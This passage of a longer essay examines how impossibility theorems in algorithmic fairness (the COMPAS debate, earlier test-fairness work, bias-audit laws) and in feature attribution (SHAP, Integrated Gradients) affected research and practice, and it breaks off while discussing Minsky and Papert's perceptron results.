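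Chouldechova argues for error rates by calculating how much the mistakes harm each group. If a high-risk label adds 12 months to a sentence, the average non-reoffender in group A serves 0.40 × 12 = 4.8 extra months, and the average one in group B serves about 2.1. In the COMPAS data, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times higher for Black non-reoffenders than for white ones, and still 1.72 times higher after she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge. This argument depends on the label's consequences. Where a high score brings help instead, a false positive may even be a benefit, and missing people who need help becomes the more serious error.

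Calibration arguably matters most when someone relies on the score as information, and error rates when the label itself triggers a penalty. Michele Loi and Christoph Heitz also judge case by case, asking whether a departure from calibration leaves one group worse off than another. But philosophers and legal scholars have not agreed, and the theorems published in 2026 identify more conflicts without ranking the measures. Penn and Patty observe that the impossibility results changed the question from which rule is best to which trade-off is acceptable. They add that the question cannot be answered from the formulas, because these do not specify whose errors matter or how much harm each error does. Some critics go further and deny that fairness is a property of a score.

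## "The theorem shows that the wrong question was asked": fairness beyond the formulas, and what users did

The COMPAS dispute was mostly about which errors a fair score should equalise. Because the fairness measures conflict, some critics would drop that question and ask what courts should do with people who look risky. Green and Hu (2018), in *The Myth in the Methodology*, object to the phrase "impossibility of fairness" because the theorems rule out only the exact balance of three group statistics. They fear that the phrase encourages resignation, since people may conclude that all answers are equally good if none is perfect.

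Comparing groups also misses other problems. COMPAS misclassified many defendants of both races, which would be a fault even if the errors were evenly spread. Judges sentence people for several reasons, including deterrence, rehabilitation and just punishment, but only the risk of reoffending is given a score. Green and Hu suspect that judges who see the score will give risk more weight, which would change sentencing policy without public debate.

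### Before and after the decision

Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, develops these complaints into a programme using the distinction in law and philosophy between formal and substantive equality. Formal equality means treating like cases alike at the moment of decision. A college that judges all applicants by the same grades and test scores satisfies it, even if some went to much worse schools. Substantive equality means removing the social hierarchies that made the applicants' records differ.

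Green's best argument concerns a perfect risk score. Suppose again that 500 of the 1,000 people in group A will reoffend, and 300 of the 1,000 in group B. A perfect score labels exactly those people high-risk. It makes no errors, so it meets every requirement in the theorems. A court that detains everyone with the label still locks up 50 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B. If group A's higher rate comes from discrimination, Green argues, the court is punishing people for what society did to them, so even a perfect score may lead to unjust results.

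This depends on where the difference in base rates comes from. Green holds that the racial gap in US crime rates is real, not just a product of biased arrest records, and that past and present discrimination caused it. Someone who accepts both claims may still think a court has to protect the public from dangerous people, whatever made them dangerous.

Green proposes reforms that reduce the gap in risk before the decision and reforms that make a high-risk label less harmful after it. The gap could be reduced, for example, through better access to education, welfare and affordable housing, each of which has lowered crime in studies that Green cites. To reduce the harm of the label, several US jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and saw no rise in reoffending. Green also cites evidence that pretrial detention prevents some crime while it lasts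 but makes people more likely to offend later, with no net effect on crime.

I don't think either reform quite escapes the theorem. The first would make the base rates equal, which is one of the theorem's exceptions, but that would take years, and courts have to decide about defendants in the meantime. The second lowers the stakes but doesn't change the arithmetic. Green half concedes this, writing that without these harms the conflict would not arise "or, at least, would not be so concerning", and the weaker claim is the correct one.

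Green still considers the formulas appropriate when the gap between groups doesn't reflect a social hierarchy and the decision doesn't make one worse. But people disagree about whether these conditions hold, and Green admits that supporters of the formal approach tend to see no hierarchy even in pretrial detention. What can be done also depends on who is supposed to act. A company that sells hiring software can't change housing policy the way a legislature can, and may have little reason to study social hierarchies at all.

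### Predicting who needs help

A more specific version of the second kind of reform is to keep predicting risk but respond with support. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* (Raghavan, 2024), a survey by one of the people who proved the theorem for probability scores, describes two such proposals. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson argues that courts confuse risk with blame. A high score means that someone is likely to be arrested but doesn't show what they deserve, so a court could just as well respond by offering help.

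The other proposal comes from Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2017), in *Interventions over Predictions*. They point out that most risk assessments are already meant to guide interventions as well as make predictions. The tools of the 1970s relied on facts such as age and criminal record, which predict well but can't be changed. From the 1980s, developers added factors that a programme might change, such as unemployment and drug use, even though many of these predict less well. Participants in the COMPAS debate mostly ignored this and treated the tools as forecasts.

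Barabas and colleagues think that forecasting methods are wrong for choosing treatments, because they find correlations and a treatment has to act on causes. People without jobs may reoffend more often, but if addiction causes both the unemployment and the crime, finding them jobs may achieve little. They want researchers to estimate what would lower a person's risk, which is a better question for a probation officer but harder to answer. A court can eventually see whether someone was arrested again, but not whether the same person would have been arrested without the programme, so nobody can directly count how often the estimates are wrong.

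Raghavan replies to both proposals that predicting need is still prediction, so the theorem applies if the groups need help at different rates.

Suppose the imperfect score from the earlier example, which wrongly flagged a much larger share of group A than of group B, now predicts who needs job training, and the people it flags get a place on a course. Those wrongly flagged in group A are offered training they don't need instead of being jailed. Lowering the share wrongly flagged in group A to match group B, while keeping the labels equally reliable, would mean missing most of the people in group A who do need training. Hardly anyone would want that, so the choice between the measures is now fairly easy.

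Raghavan accepts that unequal errors may be less troubling when the decision is meant to help. Green had made essentially the same point two years earlier, arguing that the conflict harms people through the consequences of bad scores, so making those consequences milder reduces the harm.

The conflict becomes serious again when help is scarce, because giving a place to someone who doesn't need it leaves one fewer for everyone else. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026), which also distinguishes formal from substantive equality, concedes that limited resources force a society to decide who gets extra support, and calls for public discussion of that decision. "Support" from a criminal court may also be compulsory, and a defendant who must attend a treatment programme or go to jail has reason to care about false positives.

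### The theorem as a legal argument

In Pennsylvania, opponents of risk scores brought the theorem into a court case. Two nonprofits and ten people in jail sued Philadelphia's bail magistrates in 2019 for setting cash bail without considering what defendants could pay. The state's supreme court asked a senior judge to investigate. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Philadelphia Community Bail Fund v. First Judicial District Arraignment Magistrates*, the judge found the system basically sound but suggested several improvements, including a risk-assessment tool.

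The research institute AI Now (2019) filed a brief against that suggestion. Raghavan reports that AI Now based its argument partly on the impossibility results and called the different measures of racial fairness "currently irreconcilable".

If this argument counts against the tool, it also counts against the guesses magistrates would have gone on making without it, because the theorem covers human guesses too. It supports the brief's conclusion only if the court is willing to stop basing bail on predicted risk at all. There are direct arguments for that which don't depend on the theorem, such as Bernard Harcourt's view that punishment should depend on what people have done and not on what they may do. *Amicus brief on risk assessment instruments in Pennsylvania*, Koepke's summary for the organisation Upturn, describes a parallel brief that made the more ordinary objections that the tools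 learn and reinforce old racial disparities and can't forecast danger accurately.

The case ended in July 2020 with a short order from the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania, *Phila Com Bail Fund, et al s v. Arraign Ct Mags (miscellaneous)* (2020). The judges took no position on risk tools, but they sent their rules committees a proposal to reject such tools in bail decisions and cited the opponents' briefs, from AI Now, Upturn and a Harvard and MIT group. Nothing in the order suggests that the theorem persuaded anyone.

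### The same argument in 1971

Researchers who studied school and employment tests had already faced many of the same problems. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) traces this history from the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which led people to ask whether standardised tests discriminated illegally.

In 1966 Anne Cleary proposed that a test is biased if its predictions are consistently too high or too low for some group. This definition is close to calibration. Cleary compared SAT scores with college grades at three institutions and found little bias. Later, larger studies found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they went on to get. Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a test could pass Cleary's check and still select too few people from one group. He wanted the number selected from each group to be proportional to the number who would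 succeed. The risk score in the example above passes Thorndike's check exactly, since it labels 500 people in group A, where 500 reoffend, and 300 in group B, where 300 do.

The same year, Richard Darlington put these ideas into one notation. He wrote a for the correlation between group and an outcome such as college grades, and t for the correlation between test score and that outcome. Each definition of fairness then determines how strongly the test score may correlate with the group. The last column assumes that a is 0.2 and t is 0.5.

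| Definition | Correlation of score with group | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary's | a/t | 0.4 |
| Thorndike's | a | 0.2 |
| No link between score and group among people with the same outcome | a × t | 0.1 |
| No link between score and group at all | 0 | 0 |

Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions agree only if a/t = a, so either t = 1 (the test predicts perfectly) or a = 0 (the outcome is unrelated to the group). These are the two exceptions in the 2016 theorem. The third row matches the COMPAS dispute even more closely because it corresponds to equal error rates, and setting it equal to Cleary's definition gives the same two exceptions. Darlington's version is less general, though. Hutchinson and Mitchell believe the translation into correlations works only when all the quantities follow bell curves, which group membership does not.

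In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed another definition of fairness, equal true positive rates, which machine learning researchers reinvented in 2016 as "equality of opportunity". In March 1976 the Journal of Educational Measurement devoted an issue to the subject. Its lead article considered requiring equal true positive and true negative rates, but rejected the idea partly because of a mistaken belief that it required equal base rates.

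Work on quantitative definitions then seems to have stopped. Looking back in 2001, Cole and a co-author called its results "ultimately disappointing" because nobody had found an agreed way to tell whether a test was fair.

Hutchinson and Mitchell's explanation is that the field had several competing definitions and no clear way to say when one was preferable. By the mid-1970s, its members were saying that each definition contained a set of values and that statistics could not choose between them. Some also said that the definitions hid the real problem of finding a rational basis for helping disadvantaged people. Melvin Novick and Nancy Petersen wanted to replace the definitions with a calculation of costs and benefits that counted reducing disadvantage as a benefit. Green and others have said something quite similar since 2016.

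The debate over standardised tests parallels the one over risk scores in its mathematics, in the reaction to that mathematics, and even in its politics. The Association of Black Psychologists called for a moratorium on standardised tests in 1969, and supporters of testing replied that interviews would be more biased, much as supporters of risk scores now say that judges are more biased.

It is weaker as a forecast. The busiest years of research came after Darlington's proof. Research stopped about five years after the proof, but the timing alone doesn't show whether that was because researchers had run out of ideas or because politics or funding had changed. Machine learning researchers were still publishing new fairness theorems in 2026, ten years after their own impossibility results. Their field is much larger and has a steady supply of new systems to examine, which may be enough to sustain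 the research without any agreement on definitions.

### What courts and companies did

Developers of risk scores mostly kept the measure they already used. Raghavan reports that they have settled on calibration and that some defend it with the American Psychological Association's standards for educational testing. The definition of fairness that survived in practice from the testing debate is therefore fairly close to Cleary's.

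One practical reason for this choice is that, as Green notes, machine learning models usually satisfy this kind of measure without special effort. The measure also suits a seller who doesn't control how customers use the product. Cleary worked for the Educational Testing Service, and Hutchinson and Mitchell observe that a test's designer may not know who will take it or how many places a college has. A company selling risk scores is in the same position because error rates, unlike calibration, depend on where each court draws the line between low and high risk.

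Courts kept adopting the tools. *Risk Assessment Explained*, published by The Appeal soon after Congress passed the First Step Act in 2018, reports that nearly every state and the federal system used risk assessment in some form. The Act required a new federal tool, partly to connect prisoners with services, the use Barabas and colleagues recommend.

Opposition grew at the same time. In the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *More than 100 Civil Rights, Digital Justice, and Community-Based Organizations Raise Concerns*, a bail fund in Brooklyn complains that New York City's system rated 88 per cent of its clients as a moderate or high flight risk, although people do return for their court dates. This complaint is about accuracy and would stand even if the fairness theorems were false.

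What judges do with a risk score may also matter more than how the score itself treats different groups. *Judging Risk* surveyed judges about risk assessment in sentencing and found them divided. It also found no detailed regulation of what the tools must contain or how courts should review them. Green cites evidence that pretrial tools did not increase releases as much as expected, largely because judges responded to the recommendations in harsh and racially biased ways. Calibrating the score or equalizing its error rates would not prevent such responses.

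### The measures that laws and toolkits use

US law limits the choice of measure. According to Green, setting a higher risk threshold for Black defendants, one way to equalise error rates, would often be illegal disparate treatment. Disparate impact law also restricts neutral-looking rules that fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups. Green links disparate treatment to formal equality and disparate impact partly to substantive equality, so the law contains some of the same tension as the formulas. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) finds a similar gap in Europe between treating everyone identically and making up for past discrimination.

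New York City's Local Law 144 uses a much simpler measure. It requires employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion to publish the results of a bias audit, including an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 30 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Calculating the ratio doesn't require knowing which applicants would have done the job well. This helps because an employer never finds out how the people it rejected would have performed, so it cannot calculate full error rates.

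A law that requires only one fairness measure avoids the conflict the theorem describes, but disparities on other measures remain. A tool could have an impact ratio of 1 and still pick the best men and a random selection of women.

Software companies such as IBM, Microsoft and Google instead provide fairness toolkits with many measures. Raghavan points out that practically any model will fail at least one test in a toolkit that contains the conflicting measures. Such a toolkit can reveal problems worth investigating, but passing every test cannot be the minimum standard.

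Somebody therefore has to choose a fairness measure, and there is little good evidence about how people do it. Researchers have asked members of the public which measures seem fair, and have built software that lets designers explore the trade-offs. Raghavan reports that such software helped users express their values. This is encouraging, but people in a study have been asked to think about the choice, while a product team with a deadline may report whichever measure appears in the law or comes first in the toolkit.

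### Language models

Large language models make the choice harder, because most fairness measures assume a known decision, a known outcome and a short list of groups. Anthis and colleagues argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2025) that these measures do not carry over to general-purpose models, which serve too many groups and uses to list. Their argument is mainly conceptual, whereas Chouldechova proved a theorem. They recommend judging models in particular contexts and holding developers responsible for the outcomes in those contexts.

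Raghavan describes a related 2021 theorem by Tosca Lechner and colleagues. They proved that no single way of processing data can ensure that predictions made from it treat groups alike in every task, because what counts as fair depends on the task and the population. A language model's developer faces a similar difficulty, since customers choose the tasks after the model is finished.

Language models are easier to check for fairness in specific uses. If an employer uses one to sort job applications, an auditor can calculate its impact ratio as for any other hiring tool. But there may be no yes-or-no decision to count when the same model tutors children or drafts letters. Thorndike's 1971 advice to judge how a test is used, rather than the scores themselves, applies rather better to these models than most of the later formulas do.

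## "The theorem discredits the tool": feature attribution and its continued use

Someone who is denied a loan may want to know why, and so may the people who have to check the lender's model. Feature attribution methods give each of the model's inputs, or features, a score to help explain its decision. Two of the best-known methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, date from 2017, and their inventors backed them with mathematical guarantees. A theorem from 2022 shows that any method with two of these guarantees can be no better than guessing at answering some common questions about a model. Some researchers want to discard the tools, others want to repair them, and many people use them as before.

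### How the scores work

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which applies a formula that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing a group's earnings among its members. SHAP starts from the model's average output, reveals the features' actual values one at a time, and records how much the expected output changes at each step. A feature's score is the average change when its value is revealed, taken over every possible order of the features.

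Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, work through a small model with two features, each 0 or 1.

| Feature A | Feature B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose both features are 1, so the output is 1. The average of the four outputs is 0.75. Revealing A first raises the expected output to 1, a change of 0.25. Revealing B first raises it to 1.25, and revealing A then lowers it to 1, a change of −0.25. A's score is the average of these two changes, which is 0. B's changes are 0.5 and 0, so its score is 0.25. Yet A is the only feature that can change the output by itself. Changing A alone would raise the output to 1.5, and changing B alone would leave it at 1.

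Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed for neural networks, compares the input x with a baseline b, such as a completely black image. It moves in a straight line from b to x and measures at every point how steeply the output f changes with each feature. The score of feature i is

(xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(b + α(x − b)) dα,

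which is the change in the feature times the average slope along the line.

A simpler method would use only the slope at x, known as the gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues reject this because of cases where the output rises from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline. Integrated Gradients gives a score of 1. This score explains why the output is higher than at the baseline, while the gradient shows what a small change in the feature would do. Much of the later trouble comes from people using Integrated Gradients to predict the effect of a small change.

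SHAP and Integrated Gradients both satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy, means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at a baseline, which for SHAP is usually an average over the data. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Both methods explain only how outputs depend on inputs, unlike methods that explain a network's internal workings.

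The inventors presented such properties as the foundation of their methods. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley's formula satisfies completeness and two other reasonable requirements. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to mathematical properties because they could not tell whether a bad experimental result came from the model, the altered test data or the attribution method. Completeness is still highly regarded. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states that completeness "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions".

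### One feature is enough

When a model has only one feature, completeness fixes that feature's score at f(x) − f(b). Suppose three lenders award points based on how many credit cards an applicant holds, and the baseline applicant has none.

| Cards | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender A | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Lender B | 0 | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| Lender C | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

For an applicant with two cards, every complete method gives a score of 20 for all three lenders. But to gain points, the applicant should get another card when dealing with Lender A and cancel one when dealing with Lender B. Neither change would help with Lender C. The score correctly describes the gap from the baseline, but it doesn't indicate which change, if any, would gain points.

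*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) extended this to models with many features. If a model uses only one of its features, then by linearity that feature's score is the same as if the others did not exist, and by completeness the score equals the model's output for the applicant minus its output at the baseline. Changing the model's output at the baseline, far from the applicant, can therefore give the feature any score without changing how the model behaves near the applicant.

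They state the result as a hypothesis test. A user sees only the scores and has to decide whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases. Sensitivity is the probability of answering "falls" when it falls, and specificity is the probability of answering "rises" when it rises, each measured on the model for which the user's rule does worst. For every complete and linear method and every rule,

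specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Someone who ignores the scores and answers "falls" 30 per cent of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. No rule based on the scores can make the two sum to more than 1, because a rising model and a falling model can have the same scores, so the user has to treat them alike. The same limit applies to deciding whether a feature matters at all.

The main premise is that the class of possible models is rich enough to include the altered ones. Neural networks of moderate size meet this premise, but linear models do not, because their slope near the applicant is the same as everywhere else, and for them the scores usually give the right answer. The theorem also requires the baseline to include cases outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as baselines nearly always do.

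This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how well the scores work on the models people actually train. But the failures don't require contrived models. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a very simple family of curves, axⁿ − x with a chosen at random, and found that for a range of baselines the sign of the score contradicts the slope at x = 1 between 25 and 50 per cent of the time.

There is also nothing wrong with SHAP's arithmetic. The theorem discredits using the scores to infer what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who made this inference in a study of cancer trials. The researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results. Feature A in the two-feature model shows why that is unsafe.

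Even someone who only wants to divide up a prediction must choose between methods, because more than one satisfies completeness and linearity. For a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives the first number all the credit, while Shapley's formula splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

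### Testing the scores, and testing the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues then checked whether real models behave better than the theorem requires. They used five standard tabular datasets, on subjects such as wine and credit approval, and three collections of small images. For each dataset they trained ten neural networks and picked 20 test cases. The two tasks were to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more, and to detect whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They found the right answers by changing the feature by up to 10 per cent of its range and rerunning the model.

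SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. On tabular data, methods that use only the neighbourhood of the input sometimes did much better. These included the plain gradient and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for slightly altered inputs. On images, every method performed close to random guessing. The results for Integrated Gradients also depended on the baseline, and users cannot know in advance which baseline suits their task.

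Both tasks concern small changes, which favours the local methods, and the image features were single pixels, which few users care about individually. But both tasks are fair tests of how people use the scores, and they make it hard to argue that the theorem's bad cases never occur.

The alternative that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to decide exactly what you want to know and then ask the model. An applicant to Lender B needs only two extra queries, at one card and at three. More generally, suppose that a user wants to detect whether changing a feature by up to δ can change the output by ε, and that the output never changes more than L times as fast as the feature. With n random queries, the probability of detecting such an effect is

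1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

and there are no false alarms. If L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 per cent.

The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, the same level of confidence takes roughly 20,000 queries. The approach also requires access to the model and a precise question. A chart of SHAP scores is probably most tempting when someone wants to understand a prediction in general and has no such question.

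### Advice that vanishes and rankings that flip

In this research, recourse means advice on how to change a decision. Many researchers also want explanations to be robust, so that people with nearly identical features get nearly identical advice. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proved that for some models no attribution method can both provide recourse and be robust. The theorem covers LIME and the gradient too, because it doesn't assume completeness or linearity.

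Suppose the output is x², and a user wants to raise it by at least 1 but can change x by at most 2. A user at x = 1 has to increase x, and one at x = −1 has to decrease it. Between −0.75 and 0.75, either direction works. If the advice changes smoothly from "decrease" to "increase", it must pass through zero somewhere in this range. A user at that point gets no advice, although either direction would work.

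The team tested this on a problem based on van Erven's own failure to find out why the Dutch railways had rejected a photo for a transport card. Their imitation of the checking system accepts a photo if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. For one rejected photo, SHAP, LIME and the gradient methods all produced maps with the same value for every pixel. Following these maps would not have got the photo accepted, but darkening the background would have.

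This conflict is narrower than the one Bilodeau and colleagues found, since it arises only near points where the right direction changes. Listing several options instead of one is a fairly easy solution. Where that is impossible, Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness, because the purpose of recourse is to give useful advice.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, examine what happens when a company retrains its model. Suppose applicants' incomes and debt-to-income ratios are strongly correlated. Two models trained on the same data with different random seeds may predict equally well, yet one relies mainly on income and the other mainly on debt. A ranking of features that stays the same for both models, and puts one of these two features above the other, must misdescribe one of the models. In the paper's terms, no ranking can be faithful, stable and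 complete. ("Complete" here means that the ranking decides every pair of features. It has nothing to do with scores adding up.)

The proof takes four lines, but its stability requirement is demanding, since accurate explanations of two models that rely on different features should differ. The survey in the same paper is more informative. It found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. The suggested remedy is to train at least 25 models, average their SHAP scores, and report a tie where the average cannot separate two features. Caraker and colleagues report that this reduces the share of rankings that flip to below 1 per cent.

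The average describes what a training procedure tends to learn, which is useful to a scientist studying the data but less useful to an applicant rejected by one particular model.

Caraker and colleagues, who prove theorems about the same tool, also describe the 2022 theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. This is wrong, since SHAP has both.

### Earlier warnings

Experiments had given reasons to doubt feature attribution well before 2022. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested attribution methods that highlight the supposedly important parts of an image. One test replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones, layer by layer. The other trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise its examples. An explanation of what a network has learned should change a great deal in both cases.

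The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed when the team randomised the network's parameters. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. The result for Integrated Gradients was mixed. The outline of a bird remained visible after the team randomised much of the network, but the signs of the scores no longer matched the original ones. The method multiplies gradients by the difference between the input and the baseline, so the input image itself appears in the map. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced maps that looked much like some of the explanations.

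*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the tested methods as having fully passed. Passing does not ensure that a method performs well, since the gradient passed but did little better than guessing on images in the 2022 experiments.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked what practitioners do when attribution methods contradict each other. They interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies, all of whom used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree.

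In a separate study, 25 people, about half of them from universities, compared pairs of explanations for a neural network trained on the COMPAS data. Participants who saw a disagreement could say which explanation they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP, a common version of SHAP, in 67 per cent of the disagreements where it was an option. A third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and one participant called Integrated Gradients "more rigorous" than a rival because of its paper and axioms. The mathematical guarantees therefore influenced users, at least in this small group.

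Nearly another third of the reasons participants gave were that an explanation matched their intuition. This is worrying because networks with random parameters produced plausible pictures in the 2018 experiments. Relying on intuition also defeats the purpose of checking a model, which is to find out when it does something unexpected.

Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven followed a personal rule, such as using a favourite algorithm; five had no way of deciding; and two used some measure of accuracy. The 86 per cent who, according to the paper, either used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do were therefore 12 of these 14 people. The study also appeared before the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, so it can't show how anyone reacted to that result.

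### Discard, repair or keep

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining opaque models after the fact when the stakes are high. Two of Rudin's reasons, as Fokkema and colleagues summarise them, are that such explanations are often unfaithful to the model and often give too little detail. The alternative is a model simple enough to read directly, which avoids the problem of the three lenders because anyone can look up what a third credit card would do. Correlated features remain a problem, though. Lasso, a standard way of fitting simple linear models, tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others, so retraining can change which one appears in the model. Complex models are also often more accurate, as Krishna and colleagues note, and an organisation that has already bought one may not be able to replace it.

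Joao Marques-Silva and colleagues have produced some of the sharpest examples against SHAP, and they work on a more rigorous kind of explanation, a smallest set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. In the two-feature model, A = 1 guarantees an output of 1 whatever B is, so the explanation is A alone. But their 2025 paper tries to repair SHAP instead of replacing it. Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula and attribute SHAP's failures to the quantity it uses in that formula, the average output when only some features are known. They propose other quantities and report that the new scores avoid all the known bad cases. That is encouraging, though it doesn't rule out cases that nobody has found yet.

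*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes another repair, which is to train models so that different attribution methods agree about them. But agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. In the credit card example, all complete methods agree on a score of 20, and none helps the applicant.

The same paper suggests using explanations alongside other ways of testing a model. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues had also mentioned exploratory use by developers. For example, a developer who sees a high score on a watermark could remove the watermark and check whether the prediction changes. This use is probably the easiest to defend, since a misleading high score wastes only a few queries. A misleading score of zero is more dangerous, because the developer may then not run the check at all.

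The computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg gave a more general reason for pessimism in a 2023 workshop talk, which Jessica Hullman described on a statistics blog. Researchers have extended Shapley values to score combinations of features as well as single features. These scores describe a model exactly if they cover combinations as large as any the model uses, but with 30 features there can be over a billion combinations. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly for models simple enough to need little explanation. After the workshop, Hullman expected the field to continue anyway.

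### Why people still use the scores

The tools have spread well beyond machine learning research. Bilodeau and colleagues list uses of SHAP and Integrated Gradients in clinical trials, intensive-care alerts, cancer diagnosis and prognosis, and chemistry. In 2025, Létoffé and colleagues still described SHAP as arguably one of the most widely used methods of its kind. These examples show that people use the scores where mistakes matter, but not how common this is or whether it has changed since the theorem.

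Legal demands for explanations may help keep the tools in use. US lenders have to give rejected applicants reasons under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and Caraker and colleagues warn that retraining a model could be enough to change the main reason from income to debt. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act covers "known and foreseeable circumstances" in which a high-risk system may cause harm, and they argue that unstable SHAP rankings are one of these. Both claims are the researchers' own readings of the law, and neither law prescribes SHAP. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment has postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties until at least December 2027.

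Von Luxburg also pointed out in her talk that a company required by such laws to explain a refusal may not want to reveal its real grounds. Since attribution methods disagree, the company can pick whichever one gives the most convenient answer and still follow a recognised procedure.

Ignorance explains some of the continued use of feature attribution. Krishna and colleagues cite earlier research that found data scientists often misunderstand interpretability tools, and three participants in their own study said they had not really paid attention to whether methods disagreed. But ignorance cannot explain specialists' choices. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues and still uses axioms such as completeness as its main way of comparing methods.

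The lack of a substitute seems to matter more, though this depends on the user. Someone with a precise question and access to the model can query it directly, so still using SHAP for that is hard to justify. But users who need a quick summary of any model, for a manager or a regulator, have no equally convenient alternative. Several participants in Krishna and colleagues' study said they wanted guidance from researchers.

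There is little evidence that people keep using the scores because they work well enough. The scores are reliable for linear models and may be adequate for nearly linear ones, but in the 2022 experiments they did badly even on small tables of data. One reader of Hullman's post, who had studied decision tools in acute care, said that they had never met a clinician who found SHAP values useful under time pressure, and that hospitals often drop such tools within a month or two. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that some users judge the scores by whether they help, without relying on a theorem.

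Most users cannot easily make that judgement. People who kept using cross-validation despite the no-free-lunch theorem could check its choices against new data. But in most real applications of feature attribution, nobody knows the true importance of each feature, as Krishna and colleagues point out, so a misleading chart of scores looks just like an accurate one.

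## Does a proof change practice without a replacement method?

People kept using SHAP after a damaging theorem partly because many of them had nothing equally convenient to switch to. Perhaps a proof changes practice only when a replacement is ready. The responses to three other theorems, about early neural networks, clustering and database privacy, give some evidence of whether this is true.

### Perceptrons

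In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to classify patterns. The simplest kind multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. Training adjusts the weights.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in *Perceptrons* (1969) that a machine that answers "yes" when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold cannot do some easy-looking tasks, whatever its weights. One is parity, telling whether an odd number of inputs are on. With two inputs, the answer should be "yes" when exactly one is on, so each weight must exceed the threshold by itself. The answer should be "no" when both are on, so the two weights together must not exceed the threshold. Both conditions can hold only if the threshold is negative. But the answer should also be "no" when both inputs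 are off and the sum is 0, so the threshold can't be negative.

Minsky and Papert also considered machines with a fixed first layer of detectors, each of which reads some of the inputs. Training changes only the weights on the detectors' outputs. Suppose such a machine computes parity, which is whether an odd number of inputs are on, and no detector reads more than k of the n inputs. Parity doesn't depend on the order of the inputs, so averaging the weights over every reordering leaves every answer correct. The weighted total then becomes a polynomial of degree at most k in the number of inputs that are on. As that number goes from 0 to n, the total has to cross the threshold n times, but a polynomial of degree k can cross it at most k times. At least one detector therefore has to read every input, which defeats the purpose of combining many simple detectors.

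The theorem doesn't cover networks that train more than one layer. Two layers are enough for the two-input problem. One unit detects whether at least one input is on, another detects whether both are on, and the output unit subtracts the second result from the first. The field lacked a well-known way to train such networks. Minsky and Papert conjectured that the extension to deeper networks would be "sterile", which turned out to be wrong. In the 1980s researchers popularised backpropagation, which works out how much each weight in every layer contributed to an error and is still used to train networks.

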